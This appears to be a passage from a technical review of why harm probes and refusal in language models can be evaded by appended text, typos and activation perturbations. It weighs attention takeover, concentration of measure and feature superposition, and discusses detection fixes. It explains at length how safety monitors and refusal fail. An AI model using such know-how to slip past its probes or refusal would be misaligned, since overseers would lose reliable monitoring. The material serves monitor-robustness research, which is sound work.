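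Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the attacks by scaling down some of the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens. They reduced the 1 percent of contributions with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. Attack success fell from about 60 percent to 9 percent on Gemma 2, 16 percent on Qwen 2.5 and 24 percent on Llama 3.1. These are 2.5- to 6.4-fold reductions, although the paper gives the range as 2.5 to 10. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

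### How a loss of attention could affect many layers

This mechanism could change the readings of many probes at once without making the model represent the request as harmless. A probe's score at the last token is a weighted sum of everything the layers have added there. As a simplification, suppose the probe's margin is −2 without a request, and a harmful request adds 5, for a margin of 3. If appended text cuts the request's contribution to a fifth, the request adds only 1 and the margin is −1.

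At every layer where the last token receives less from the request, its activation contains less of the request and so crosses the probe's boundary, even if the probes at those layers point in unrelated directions. The activations over the request itself stay the same. Such a text can work without a "benign" direction, as long as the probes classify an activation as harmless when it contains little evidence of harm.

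In this case, under the same assumptions, requests with original margins of 1, 3 and 5 would end up at −1.4, −1 and −0.6. A plot of the new margins against the old ones would have a slope of 0.2, compared with 1 for a common push and 0 for a common destination.

The last token may still contain information about the request, even though the request's direct contribution to it vanishes. The dominance score counts only that direct contribution, but the suffix tokens can attend to the request and may pass information about it along. The reply's tokens can also attend to the request. Some such route must exist, because a successful attack answers the particular request. Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured the size of the suffix's contribution, not whether it points against a harmfulness direction, and they did not analyse the MLPs.

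### High scores in the middle of a prompt

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested whether probes on the last prompt token could detect disguised harmful requests. On Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 3 models with seven or eight billion parameters, the probes detected about 95 percent of plain harmful requests. When Doda placed the same requests inside templates meant to get past refusal, the rates fell to 72.2 percent on Llama, 86.9 on Mistral and 63.6 on OLMo. The probes first reduce each activation to 64 numbers, but raising this to 1,024 made little difference on Llama and Mistral and lowered the rate on OLMo.

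Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts, and in all 279 the same probe scored the request's tokens as harmful. The highest score within the request averaged 0.946 to 0.998, depending on the model, compared with only 0.12 to 0.17 at the last token. These scores do not prove that the harm signal survives, because the probes also scored some token as harmful in every prompt of a test set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Using the maximum score over all tokens therefore flagged every disguised request and every one of those harmless prompts.

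The probes were trained only on last tokens, so their scores on other tokens may mean little. Taking the maximum score across tokens can protect a monitor from appended text only if the probe has been trained to score every token it reads. Unlike appended text, templates can also place words before the request, and *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) notes that attacks which modify the prompt can weaken the harm reading there.

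Doda obtained better evidence from how activations change from token to token. Doda fitted one statistical model to the sequences of activations from plain harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts, then classified each new prompt by which model fitted it better. This method caught 90 to 95 percent of the disguised requests that the last-token probes had missed. It also flagged 6 to 15 percent of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 23 to 36 percent for the last-token probes. But Doda did not test harmless requests inside the same templates, so the method may partly be detecting the templates.

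### Ordinary typing errors

Even ordinary typos, not designed to fool a monitor, can change a probe's reading. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced single letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard and compared the activations with and without the error. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the activation at the affected token rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length hardly changed. If the length is treated as constant, a rotation of that size shifts the activation by 73 to 94 percent of its length.

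The rotation caused by a small edit fades quickly, falling below 15 percent of its original size after about ten tokens. In Llama, a typing error ten tokens before the end of a message rotated the last activation by 4.7 degrees, while replacing a final question mark with a slash, just before the readout position, rotated it by 26.4 degrees. For comparison, the last activations of different prompts were 34.6 degrees apart.

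To see how this affected monitoring, David and colleagues trained probes on layer 31 activations of Llama-3.1-8B to detect harmful requests and planted instructions. They then made two versions of the messages, one with about three small errors per message, mostly near the end, and one with an error in every second word. The table gives the loss in detection at a threshold that flags 1 percent of harmless messages.

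| David and colleagues: loss in percentage points | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear probe, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear probe, average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Probe with learned weights for each token | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Probe that takes maxima over tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A nonlinear probe at the last token lost 12.5 points when the errors were near the end, about as much as the linear one, so the readout position was the problem. Reading several tokens almost removed that loss, but it didn't remove the loss from errors spread over the whole message, because those errors affected activations throughout. Averaging over all tokens did worst, while probes that could give some tokens more weight did better.

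The errors rarely changed how the models understood the messages. A language model compared 594 pairs of replies to prompts with and without errors, and judged that the tested model had understood the same request in 94.6 percent of them. A probe can therefore lose a substantial part of its accuracy while the model still understands the request. However, Jahed and Alouani's evasion texts had a much larger effect and worked at five layers, while David and colleagues tested their probes at only one.

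Their best fix was to move the readout position. They added a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, trained a linear probe on the last token of that text, and removed the text before the model answered. The same errors near the end of the message then lowered performance by 0.6 points instead of 12.0. Training the original probe on messages with errors reduced the loss only to 3.7 points.

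This repair is evidence that appended text need not erase the harm signal. David and colleagues say that the added text dominates the activation at its end, yet the new probe recognised 99.3 percent of harmful messages with no false alarms. The text followed harmful and harmless messages alike, so the probe could not succeed by detecting the text. But on collections of messages that it had not seen in training, the probe detected only 47.2 percent of harmful messages at the same rate of false alarms, though this was better than the 38.9 percent without the added text.

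### From refusal to probe evasion

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied suffixes that were made to defeat refusal and had not been fitted to a probe, but part of their result should still apply to probes. A probe at the last template token uses the same activation that those suffixes dominate, and its score there probably reflects refusal as well as harm. A suffix that suppresses refusal should therefore also lower the probe's score.

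The claim that texts fitted to fool probes also work by taking over attention is an inference. Such a text could instead leave the request's contribution intact and add a component that points directly against the probe, which would be a common push, as in the first hypothesis. In the example with a margin of 3, adding 5 units against w gives a margin of −2, and the text's dominance score could still be modest. Measuring the dominance of texts that evade probes would help distinguish these two explanations.

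Jahed and Alouani's informal observations fit both possibilities. Phi-3 tended to write about words in the appended text, as expected if that text had taken over the last tokens. Llama-3's answers were mostly unchanged, which fits that explanation less well, although the model could still have drawn on the request directly.

Their retrained detectors don't settle the question either, because the evasion texts appeared only with the bad inputs. David and colleagues avoided that problem by adding their neutral text to every message, and the same design would work with an evasion text. If a new last-token probe could then separate harmful from harmless requests, the signal would have survived at that token along a direction the old probe missed. If the new probe failed but one trained on the request's own tokens succeeded, the signal would have survived only at those tokens.

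## The case that harmful states have harmless-looking neighbours everywhere

The third hypothesis explains evasion mainly by the number of dimensions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time can still be wrong a short distance from nearly every point, because of an effect called concentration of measure. If this effect explains evasion, then evasion reveals little about harm in particular, and a probe for French text or sport should be about as easy to evade as a probe for harmful requests.

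### From rare errors to nearby errors

Suppose that harmful activations follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and that a probe misreads 1 percent of them as harmless. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then limits how far a typical activation can be from a misread one. According to *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a whole group of proofs uses this inequality to derive adversarial examples from ordinary test error. If the probe misreads a share p of the activations, the share that lies within a distance ε of a misread one is at least

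Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε)

where Φ(z) is the share of a one-dimensional bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33. With ε = 2.33 the sum is zero, and Φ(0) is 0.5. At least half of all harmful activations therefore lie within 2.33 standard deviations of a misread one.

That distance is short compared with the length of the activations. An activation's squared length is the sum of 4,096 squares that average 1, so its length is about √4096 = 64, and the step to a misread neighbour is less than 4 percent of that. In two dimensions, the same step would be about twice a typical point's distance from the centre, because the length of the activations depends on the number of dimensions and the distance to the errors does not.

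| Share misread | Half of activations lie within | 99 percent lie within | First distance as a share of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.28 | 3.61 | 2.0 percent |
| 1 percent | 2.33 | 4.65 | 3.6 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 3.09 | 5.42 | 4.8 percent |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 | 7.4 percent |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1 percent to one in a million, only doubles the distance, so the argument applies to good classifiers as well as bad ones.

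The distances in the table are upper limits, and a linear probe reaches them. This is because, of all error regions with a given probability, the one beyond a flat boundary is farthest from the typical request. With the invented margins used earlier, which have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the probe misses one request in 700, and the typical request is 3 standard deviations from the boundary.

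Similar inequalities hold in other spaces. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) explains that on a sphere, the error region that spreads most slowly is a round cap. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes a version for strings of n bits, in which changing on the order of √n bits can raise the error rate from 1 to 50 percent. For 10,000 random bits, that is about 116 bits. Text is also made of discrete symbols, but its tokens, unlike random bits, depend heavily on one another.

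### Two spheres

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the effect on unambiguous artificial data. A network had to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point was on. A boundary at any radius in between would separate them perfectly. Yet according to *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018), in more than 60 dimensions Gilmer and colleagues could find points that a network confidently misclassified, even when it had made no mistakes on a huge test set.

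Errors can be rare and still lie close to a typical point. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. If the network misclassifies 1 percent of that sphere, half of the points are within about 0.10 of an error, which is a third of the gap between the spheres. If it misclassifies one point in a million, which a test set could easily miss, that distance is about 0.21, still less than the gap.

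But the inequality only relates an error rate to a distance and doesn't require the error rate to be above zero. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a method that solves the two-sphere task with almost no errors, even on adversarial points, after training on a modest number of examples. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) makes the related objection that the two-sphere result concerns specific classifiers, and that people seem hard to fool even though they make some mistakes.

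Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) conclude that the question in their title, *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, is ill-posed. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data distribution, the adversary's strength and the distance metric. Nobody knows the exact distribution of real images or of the activations that harmful requests produce.

### How real activations may differ

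The most doubtful assumption is that activations vary about equally in all 4,096 dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, counted the directions needed to account for 95 percent of the variance in the 384-dimensional representations of vision transformers. The count ranged from 6 to 29, depending on how strongly training penalised large weights. If a Gaussian distribution fills only 29 dimensions, a typical point has a length of about 5.4, and a step of 2.33 is 43 percent of that. With six dimensions, the same step is 95 percent of the typical length, and the misread points are no longer usefully close. These were small models sorting images into ten categories, so a large language model's activations probably vary in many more directions, but perhaps not in thousands of equally important ones.

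Low dimension doesn't necessarily make a probe safer. If real activations lie near a thin surface in activation space, a short step off that surface reaches points unlike anything in the training data, where the probe's output is largely arbitrary. The inequality doesn't cover these points because they have almost no probability. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that each image category fills most of the available dimensions, which suggests that the space away from real data is full of points that image classifiers, at least, label with confidence.

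Activations may also cluster, for instance by topic. If all the harmful requests that a probe misclassifies are about one topic, the activations for requests about other topics could be far from any misclassified activation.

Even where a misread neighbour exists, there may be no text that produces it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) concerns the gap between edited activations and those that prompts can produce. But evasion only requires a text to reach some point on the harmless side of the boundary, which is a much larger target than one particular neighbour. Random text still doesn't seem to reach it easily. In Arditi and colleagues' test on Qwen 1.8B, a random suffix left the refusal signal high.

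### Features that overlap

Concentration of measure applies to any classifier. Superposition is a more specific source of nearby errors. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in French, that has its own direction in activation space. Only 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another in 4,096 dimensions, so a model that represents more features than that must let some overlap.

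Stevinson and colleagues write the reading along the direction of feature j as

reading(j) = a(j) + sum over all other features i of a(i) × (v(i) · v(j))

Here a(i) is how strongly feature i is active and v(i) is its direction, scaled to length 1. The sum is called interference, and it usually stays small because most features are inactive on any given input.

Suppose a harm feature is active with strength 1, and a probe reads along its direction with a threshold of 0.5. A text also activates 100 unrelated features with strength 1, each with a cosine of either 1/64 or −1/64 with the harm direction, a typical size for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. If the signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total interference is usually around √100 / 64, or about 0.16, which is too small to bring the reading below the threshold. But if all the signs are negative, the total is −100 / 64, or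 about −1.56, and the reading falls from 1 to −0.56. The probe then classifies the activation as harmless, although each unrelated feature changed the reading by less than 0.02.

Interference may impair a linear probe more than it impairs the model. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that share a single dimension. When both are rarely active, a simple nonlinear readout can recover them almost perfectly, but any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The layers after the probed activation are nonlinear, so they might recover a harm feature that the probe misses.

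The link between superposition and adversarial examples goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to compress and reconstruct a list of features. The networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they packed more features into each dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition matters for them in practice.

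Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became easier to fool, apart from a dip when the features were arranged in opposite pairs. When they trained the networks on perturbed inputs (adversarial training), the networks packed in fewer features, and their average interference was half that of ordinary networks.

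Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker because nobody can directly set or measure its superposition. They used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a stand-in and found that it reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately. That could mean robust networks have less superposition, or that their activations are simpler for some other reason. Adversarial images activated more of the autoencoder's features than ordinary images did, with an average of 351 compared with 126 in the last stage. This would be expected if the perturbation works through many small overlaps, although any unusual image might have a similar effect.

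Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop features that are easy to disturb, so fewer have to share the space. In data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak ones in every run, even when an ordinary network kept all 100. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so this outcome was likely from the start. If language models behave similarly, making them robust might also make them lose some of the fainter cues that a request is harmful.

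Stevinson and colleagues showed that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable, at least in a small artificial task. When the network had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempts to fool it succeeded. They don't consider superposition necessary for vulnerability, and their results on vision transformers suggest that its importance depends on how many categories share the available dimensions. When ten image categories shared two dimensions, the overlaps between category directions strongly predicted how a perturbation would affect the other categories (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. None of these studies measured interference with a harm feature in a language model.

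### Disturbing a model's safety behaviour

Direct evidence from language models comes from adding vectors to their activations and checking whether they still refuse. In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 open models and 100 harmful prompts. They added a random vector at one layer while the model wrote its answer, and repeated the test for every layer. Another language model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

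| Gu and colleagues: unsafe answers (percent) | No added vector | Most vulnerable layer | At least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18 | 42 | 92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 11 | 43 | 80 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 6 | 23 | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 11 | 33 | 77 |

The last column probably overstates the problem. It counts a prompt if any layer produced an answer that the judge called unsafe, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 20 would flag 81 percent of prompts at least once in 32 independent attempts. The actual judge agreed with human labels on 79 percent of sampled answers. The middle column is less affected by these errors.

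The perturbations that Gu and colleagues describe as minor are very large by the measure that matters for this hypothesis. The team scaled each random vector to have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the numbers in the activation. A vector of d numbers has a length of √(d(μ² + σ²)), so the added vector was exactly as long as the activation. If the two are nearly at right angles, as random vectors usually are, adding them rotates the activation by about 45 degrees. By comparison, David and colleagues found that the last activations of entirely different prompts were only 34.6 degrees apart in Llama. In the Gaussian example, the misread neighbour was less than 4 percent of the activation's length away. The experiment therefore shows that refusal often fails after a large disturbance, but it doesn't show that harmful states have harmless-looking neighbours close by.

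The direction of the vector also mattered. With three different random draws, the rate at Llama 3.1 8B's most vulnerable layer was 42, 56 and 65 percent. In a separate comparison, directions based on the model's gradients raised the rate from 41 to 82 percent. We would expect such a difference from concentration of measure, because the nearest error lies in a particular direction that a random vector mostly misses, but we would also expect it if there were a few shared directions.

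*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, emphasised specific "fragile layers". The 2026 version concludes that the location of the most vulnerable layer is unstable. It differed between the base and safety-trained versions of a model, and it moved after further training. Some of this movement may be noise, since two analyses of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct before any further training put peak vulnerability at different layers, 19 and 14.

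The set of vulnerable prompts was much more stable than the set of vulnerable layers. A prompt that got an unsafe answer at one layer usually got one at many others. If each layer had its own unrelated errors close to every activation, failures should be spread more evenly over prompts and layers. The pattern looks more like Alotaibi and Ahmed's finding that models comply with some requests much more readily than with others, whatever the safeguard.

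As a defence, Gu and colleagues trained models to keep giving their original safe answers when a random vector was added at a vulnerable layer, then blended each trained model with its original to preserve general ability. The rate at the most vulnerable layer fell from 60 to 28 percent on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and from 36 to 13 percent on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but only from 35 to 30 percent on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Layers the training hadn't targeted also improved. The tests used the same kind of random vector as the training, so they don't show whether the models would resist directions chosen to exploit the remaining weaknesses.

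*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding random directions to a model's activations raised the rate of harmful answers from 0 to between 1 and 13 percent, depending on the model and prompt. Directions for unrelated, harmless concepts had about the same effect. These directions had almost no overlap with a known refusal direction. The added vectors were again long, from a quarter to twice the average length of an activation.

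Rates this low don't require errors in every direction. In the Gaussian example with a single flat boundary, adding a random vector as long as the activation raises the error rate from 1 percent to 5 percent, or from 0.1 percent to 1.4 percent. The variation in failures between prompts fits the third hypothesis better. No concept direction worked on more than 35 of 100 prompts, and success in one category of harm was a poor predictor of success in another. With a single boundary, a direction that moved one request a long way towards it would also move the others a long way towards it. But Korznikov and colleagues also found directions that worked on many prompts they had not been chosen for, so the weaknesses must be at least partly related.

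These experiments measured the model's answers, not a probe's readings, and the two can differ. Bailey and colleagues (2026) found that activations can look harmless to monitors while the model still behaves harmfully, though on a harder task this reduced performance.

### One change for every input

Concentration of measure predicts that each harmful activation has a neighbour that is misread as harmless. That isn't enough to predict universal evasion inputs, which use the same change to move every harmful activation to such a neighbour.

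A variation on the Gaussian example shows the difference. Suppose the 1 percent of errors lie beyond 100 separate flat boundaries at right angles to one another, with 0.01 percent of activations beyond each. Every boundary is 3.72 standard deviations from the centre. A typical activation is about 1.26 from its nearest boundary, compared with 2.33 when there is only one, but the nearest boundary differs between activations. If we take the shortest step that carries one activation across a boundary and apply it to all the others, the probe misclassifies fewer than 2 percent of them. To make it misclassify half of them with one fixed step, we would have to move 3.72 along one of the 100 directions, about three times as far. If the errors formed small pockets instead, even a long step might not work, because it would carry many activations through a pocket and out the other side.

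So the third hypothesis doesn't explain universality on its own. The boundaries near different inputs might share an orientation, as they did in the image experiments, but that would make the third hypothesis nearly the same as the first.

Superposition offers another. How much two features overlap depends on the model's weights, not on the request. In the earlier example, a text that activates those 100 unrelated features lowers the harm reading by 1.56 for every request. Stevinson and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear network, where the best perturbation for turning class j into class k is proportional to

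Wᵀ(w(k) − w(j))

W is the matrix that maps the input to the hidden layer, and w(j) and w(k) are the directions the network uses to read out the two classes. The formula does not include the input, so with only two classes, harmful and harmless, the same perturbation is best for every input. In a language model, the features that a text activates also depend on the request before it, so the effect would be less uniform. But the text would still push different requests in a common direction, through the combined effect of many irrelevant features rather than through a feature that represents "benign".

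The same theory might help explain why one text works at several layers. Stevinson and colleagues also proved that two linear networks have the same best perturbations if rotating all the feature directions of one together gives those of the other. In their experiments, perturbations fitted to one network worked on a second network 5 percent of the time when the features were arranged differently, and 98 percent of the time when the training data had forced them into similar arrangements. Probe directions rotate from layer to layer in a language model. If all the other feature directions rotate with them, the overlaps stay the same, and a text that exploits them at one layer should also work at the next. Nobody has tested whether the result extends from separate networks to the layers of one model.

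The last possibility is that the appended text brings every request to the same internal state, which it could do by taking over the last token's attention. The probe would then only have to misclassify that one state. The third hypothesis would explain why such a state is easy to find, and the attention mechanism would explain why every request ends up there. But if harmless-looking states were everywhere, ordinary appended text that drew enough attention should often reach one too. Ben-Tov and colleagues' comparison can't settle whether it does, because the ordinary text they appended dominated the last token less than successful suffixes did.

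## What the "benign" direction is

Appended text can lower a harm probe's score in three ways. It can remove the harm signal, leaving an activation like that of an ordinary harmless request. It can leave the signal in place and add real harmless content, such as the features of a genre or format that is nearly always harmless. Or it can push the activation into a region where activations from neither harmful nor harmless requests fall, but where a linear probe still produces a high-confidence score.

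The meaning of a "benign" direction depends on how the evasion text changes the model's activation. If the text removes the harm signal, the direction is just the harm direction reversed. If the text adds content, the direction corresponds to something the model represents. If the text moves the activation outside both the harmful and benign classes, the direction is a property of the probe, and we can learn little about the model from it.

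### More harmless than any harmless input

Suppose a probe has its threshold at zero. Harmful requests score 3 on average and harmless ones −3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A harmful request with a certain text attached scores −8, which is five standard deviations below the harmless average. If the scores follow a bell curve, fewer than one in three million harmless inputs would score that low.

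The probe rates the strange input, which scores −8, as more clearly harmless than a typical harmless input. The usual conversion of scores to probabilities, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), gives the typical input a 4.7 percent chance of being harmful and the strange one a 0.03 percent chance. A two-sided check that flagged scores below −6 as well as those above zero would catch the strange input, but it would also falsely flag about one harmless input in 740. It would miss a text that lowered the score only to −3.

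A more general outlier detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation h lies from the harmless average μ, allowing for how much harmless activations vary in each direction:

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records that variation. If the numbers in the activation are uncorrelated, the formula measures each number's deviation in standard deviations, squares it and adds up the results. Suppose harmless activations also vary along a second direction, at right angles to the probe's, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An activation at −3 on the probe and 12 on the second direction has an ordinary probe score, so it passes the two-sided check, but its Mahalanobis distance is 6.

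Conversely, in a large space, the detector can miss an activation that is unusual only along the probe's direction. With 4,096 uncorrelated dimensions, the squared distance of a harmless activation averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of about 90. The five standard deviations along the probe's direction add only about 25, which is too little to stand out from the normal variation. A developer therefore needs both checks to catch both kinds of unusual activation. Even so, the Mahalanobis distance works well in practice. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), it was the strongest baseline overall in a benchmark covering seven kinds of failure in language models.

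The table sets out what each explanation predicts. Ball and colleagues' suffix push and orthogonal shift measure the two components for the refusal direction.

| With the text attached | Harm signal removed | Harmless content added | Outside both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, along the probe | Fall to about −3 | Fall, but stay in the range of ordinary texts with that content | Can fall to any value, such as −8 |
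| Harmless requests, along the probe | Hardly change | Fall by about as much as harmful ones | Can also fall well below −3 |
| At right angles to the probe | Little change | A shift that also occurs in ordinary texts with that content | A large shift unlike ordinary text |
| Outlier detector | No alarm | No alarm if its training data include such texts | Alarm |

The second row matters most and is the easiest to overlook. If a text adds content that lowers the score by 6, harmful requests fall from 3 to −3 and harmless ones from −3 to −9. Whether −9 is abnormal depends on the detector's training data. If the added content is the format of a recipe and ordinary recipes score −9, the activation is normal, but a detector trained without recipes will flag it.

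For a last-token probe, the "little change" in the third row means little beyond what random text of the same length causes.

### Real features that people don't see

Researchers who studied image classifiers had a similar dispute around 2019, about whether the small changes that fool a network contain anything real. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they do. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is any function of the input, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

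average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if it still points to the right label after an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to each input. That is, for some γ above zero,

average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature helps predict the class, but small changes to the input can make it misleading. For example, the faint difference in brightness between Fawzi and colleagues' striped images predicts the class perfectly, but a tiny change reverses it.

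To find out whether ordinary photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each image in a training set, added a small perturbation that made a standard network classify the image as that class, and used the class as its label. An image labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. Its accuracy was 63.3 percent on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the accuracies were 87.9 and 96.6 percent. The perturbations towards "cat" must therefore have contained patterns that correlate with real cats.

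In a harsher version, each original class always received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently indicated the wrong answer. The new networks still reached 43.7 and 64.4 percent accuracy.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed part of this result, at least 23.5 of the roughly 88 percentage points, to faint traces of robust features in the perturbations. Some perturbations contain nothing that other networks can use. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 network 98.6 percent of the time but newly trained networks only 0.8 percent of the time. Standard perturbations fooled the new networks 52.1 percent of the time. A network trained on mislabelled images with Nakkiran's perturbations classified 2.5 percent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 23.7 percent for a network trained on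 images with standard perturbations.

Nakkiran describes a standard perturbation as having two parts. One stays within the region of natural images and carries features of the target class, while the other leads out of that region and is essentially random. This resembles the difference between adding content to an input and moving it out of both classes. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from real features, and that the failure to transfer supported their view that perturbations transfer because of shared features.

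The equivalent for a harm probe would be a cue that accompanies harmless requests in the training data but doesn't make a request harmless. The cue would be useful for classifying ordinary traffic but unreliable in text written by an adversary.

### What universal perturbations contain

These experiments used a separate perturbation for each image. The evidence for real content is more mixed for a single perturbation that works on most images.

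Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for directions in image space along which a network's decision boundaries curve most. Moving along one of these directions made almost any image look more like one particular class. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, for example, a mild diamond pattern turned a deer into a "frog". The network's score for a class was roughly a sum of two independent parts:

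score(x) ≈ G(part of x along the direction) + H(the rest of x)

The gain from moving along the direction therefore hardly depended on the image, which is the common push of the first hypothesis.

Jetley and colleagues then kept only the part of each image that lay along the most curved directions. In many cases, relatively few of these directions were enough for the network to classify correctly, and the flattest directions contributed little. Adversarial perturbations lay largely along the same directions that were useful for classification.

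Removing some of those directions was a poor defence. Jetley and colleagues did this by shrinking AlexNet's input images from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again, which lowered accuracy from 57.8 to 48.1 percent. Perturbations made for the original images then changed 42 percent of labels instead of all of them, but making the perturbations ten times as large raised the rate to 88 percent.

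This supports the added-content explanation, though the content is crude, since no person would call a diamond pattern a frog. It also makes the two-sided check harder to interpret. The class score kept rising over a wide range, so enough of a genuine class feature can presumably give an image a higher "frog" score than any picture of a frog gets. A harm score of −8 could likewise come from an unusually large amount of something that real harmless texts contain.

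These directions also weren't "benign" directions in the linear sense, because moving either way along one of them often raised the score of the same class. A linear probe's score must rise in one direction and fall in the other.

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared universal perturbations with ordinary ones, using ten groups of ImageNet categories. The universal ones were easier to recognise, and when magnified they showed shapes such as birds and the heads of dogs and cats. The patches that looked most like the target class also fooled the network most often when used alone. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, but ordinary ones did no better than chance when shifted by more than eight pixels.

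Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with mislabelled images and found that new networks learned less from universal perturbations than from ordinary ones, although the universal ones are more recognisable. Networks trained on universal perturbations classified 23.2 percent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 74.5 percent for ordinary perturbations and 10 percent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 34.3 percent even when each perturbation had to work on only 16 images. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks.

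Universal perturbations contain some information about the class, but much less than Ilyas and colleagues' result suggests. Some of the gap may come from the training set rather than the perturbations, because a network trained repeatedly on the same few patterns can learn to recognise only those patterns.

Comparing universal perturbations with ordinary ones helps explain why the universal kind looks more like content. The universal perturbations that Zhang and colleagues studied dominated the network's output, and the images behaved like noise. A perturbation fitted to one image didn't dominate in this way. The network's output for that perturbation alone was only weakly related to its output for the image and perturbation together. An image-specific perturbation can rely on details of its image, whereas a universal one has to work across different images.

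Elimadi credits Gorton and Lewis's more recent work on superposition with supplying the mechanism missing from Ilyas and colleagues' account. If a text lowered the harm reading through many small overlaps between features, it would add real content, but none of that content would mean "harmless".

### Thirty-five ways past refusal

If language models had a single "benign" direction that every evasion used, a probe that learned to recognise some methods should recognise the others. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get past refusal), covering 35 methods and 300 harmful requests, and trained probes on the last prompt token to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

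On methods that were in the training data, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on three models and at least 70 percent on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data, one at a time. Depending on the type of probe, mean accuracy on the omitted method was 41 to 51 percent on Qwen 2.5 7B, 47 to 61 percent on Gemma 7B and 55 to 62 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing gives 50 percent. Accuracy was clearly higher only on Ministral 8B, which had little safety training, at 74 to 79 percent.

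This is weaker evidence against a single direction that explains every jailbreak than it appears, because accuracy depends on the probe's threshold as well as its direction. If all methods share a direction but each also shifts every prompt by its own fixed amount, a probe could rank a new method's attempts perfectly and still put nearly all of them on the same side of its threshold. That would also explain how accuracy can fall below 50 percent. An AUC for each held-out method would show whether the probe still ranks that method's attempts correctly.

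Experiments that change the activations don't have that problem. Without any change, the five models complied on average with 21.0 percent of a set of plain harmful requests. Shifting the activations toward refusal along a linear probe's direction reduced this to 15.2 percent, while following the gradient of a small nonlinear probe reduced it to 4.8 percent. A single direction seems to capture only part of what determines success.

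The probes predicted whether an attack succeeded, not whether a request was harmful, and Kirch and colleagues say that universal features may exist that their probes couldn't find. Their result is also compatible with universal evasion inputs, because each such text needs to exploit only one weakness that most requests share, and different texts may exploit different weaknesses. But the result makes it unlikely that all such texts push activations the same way.

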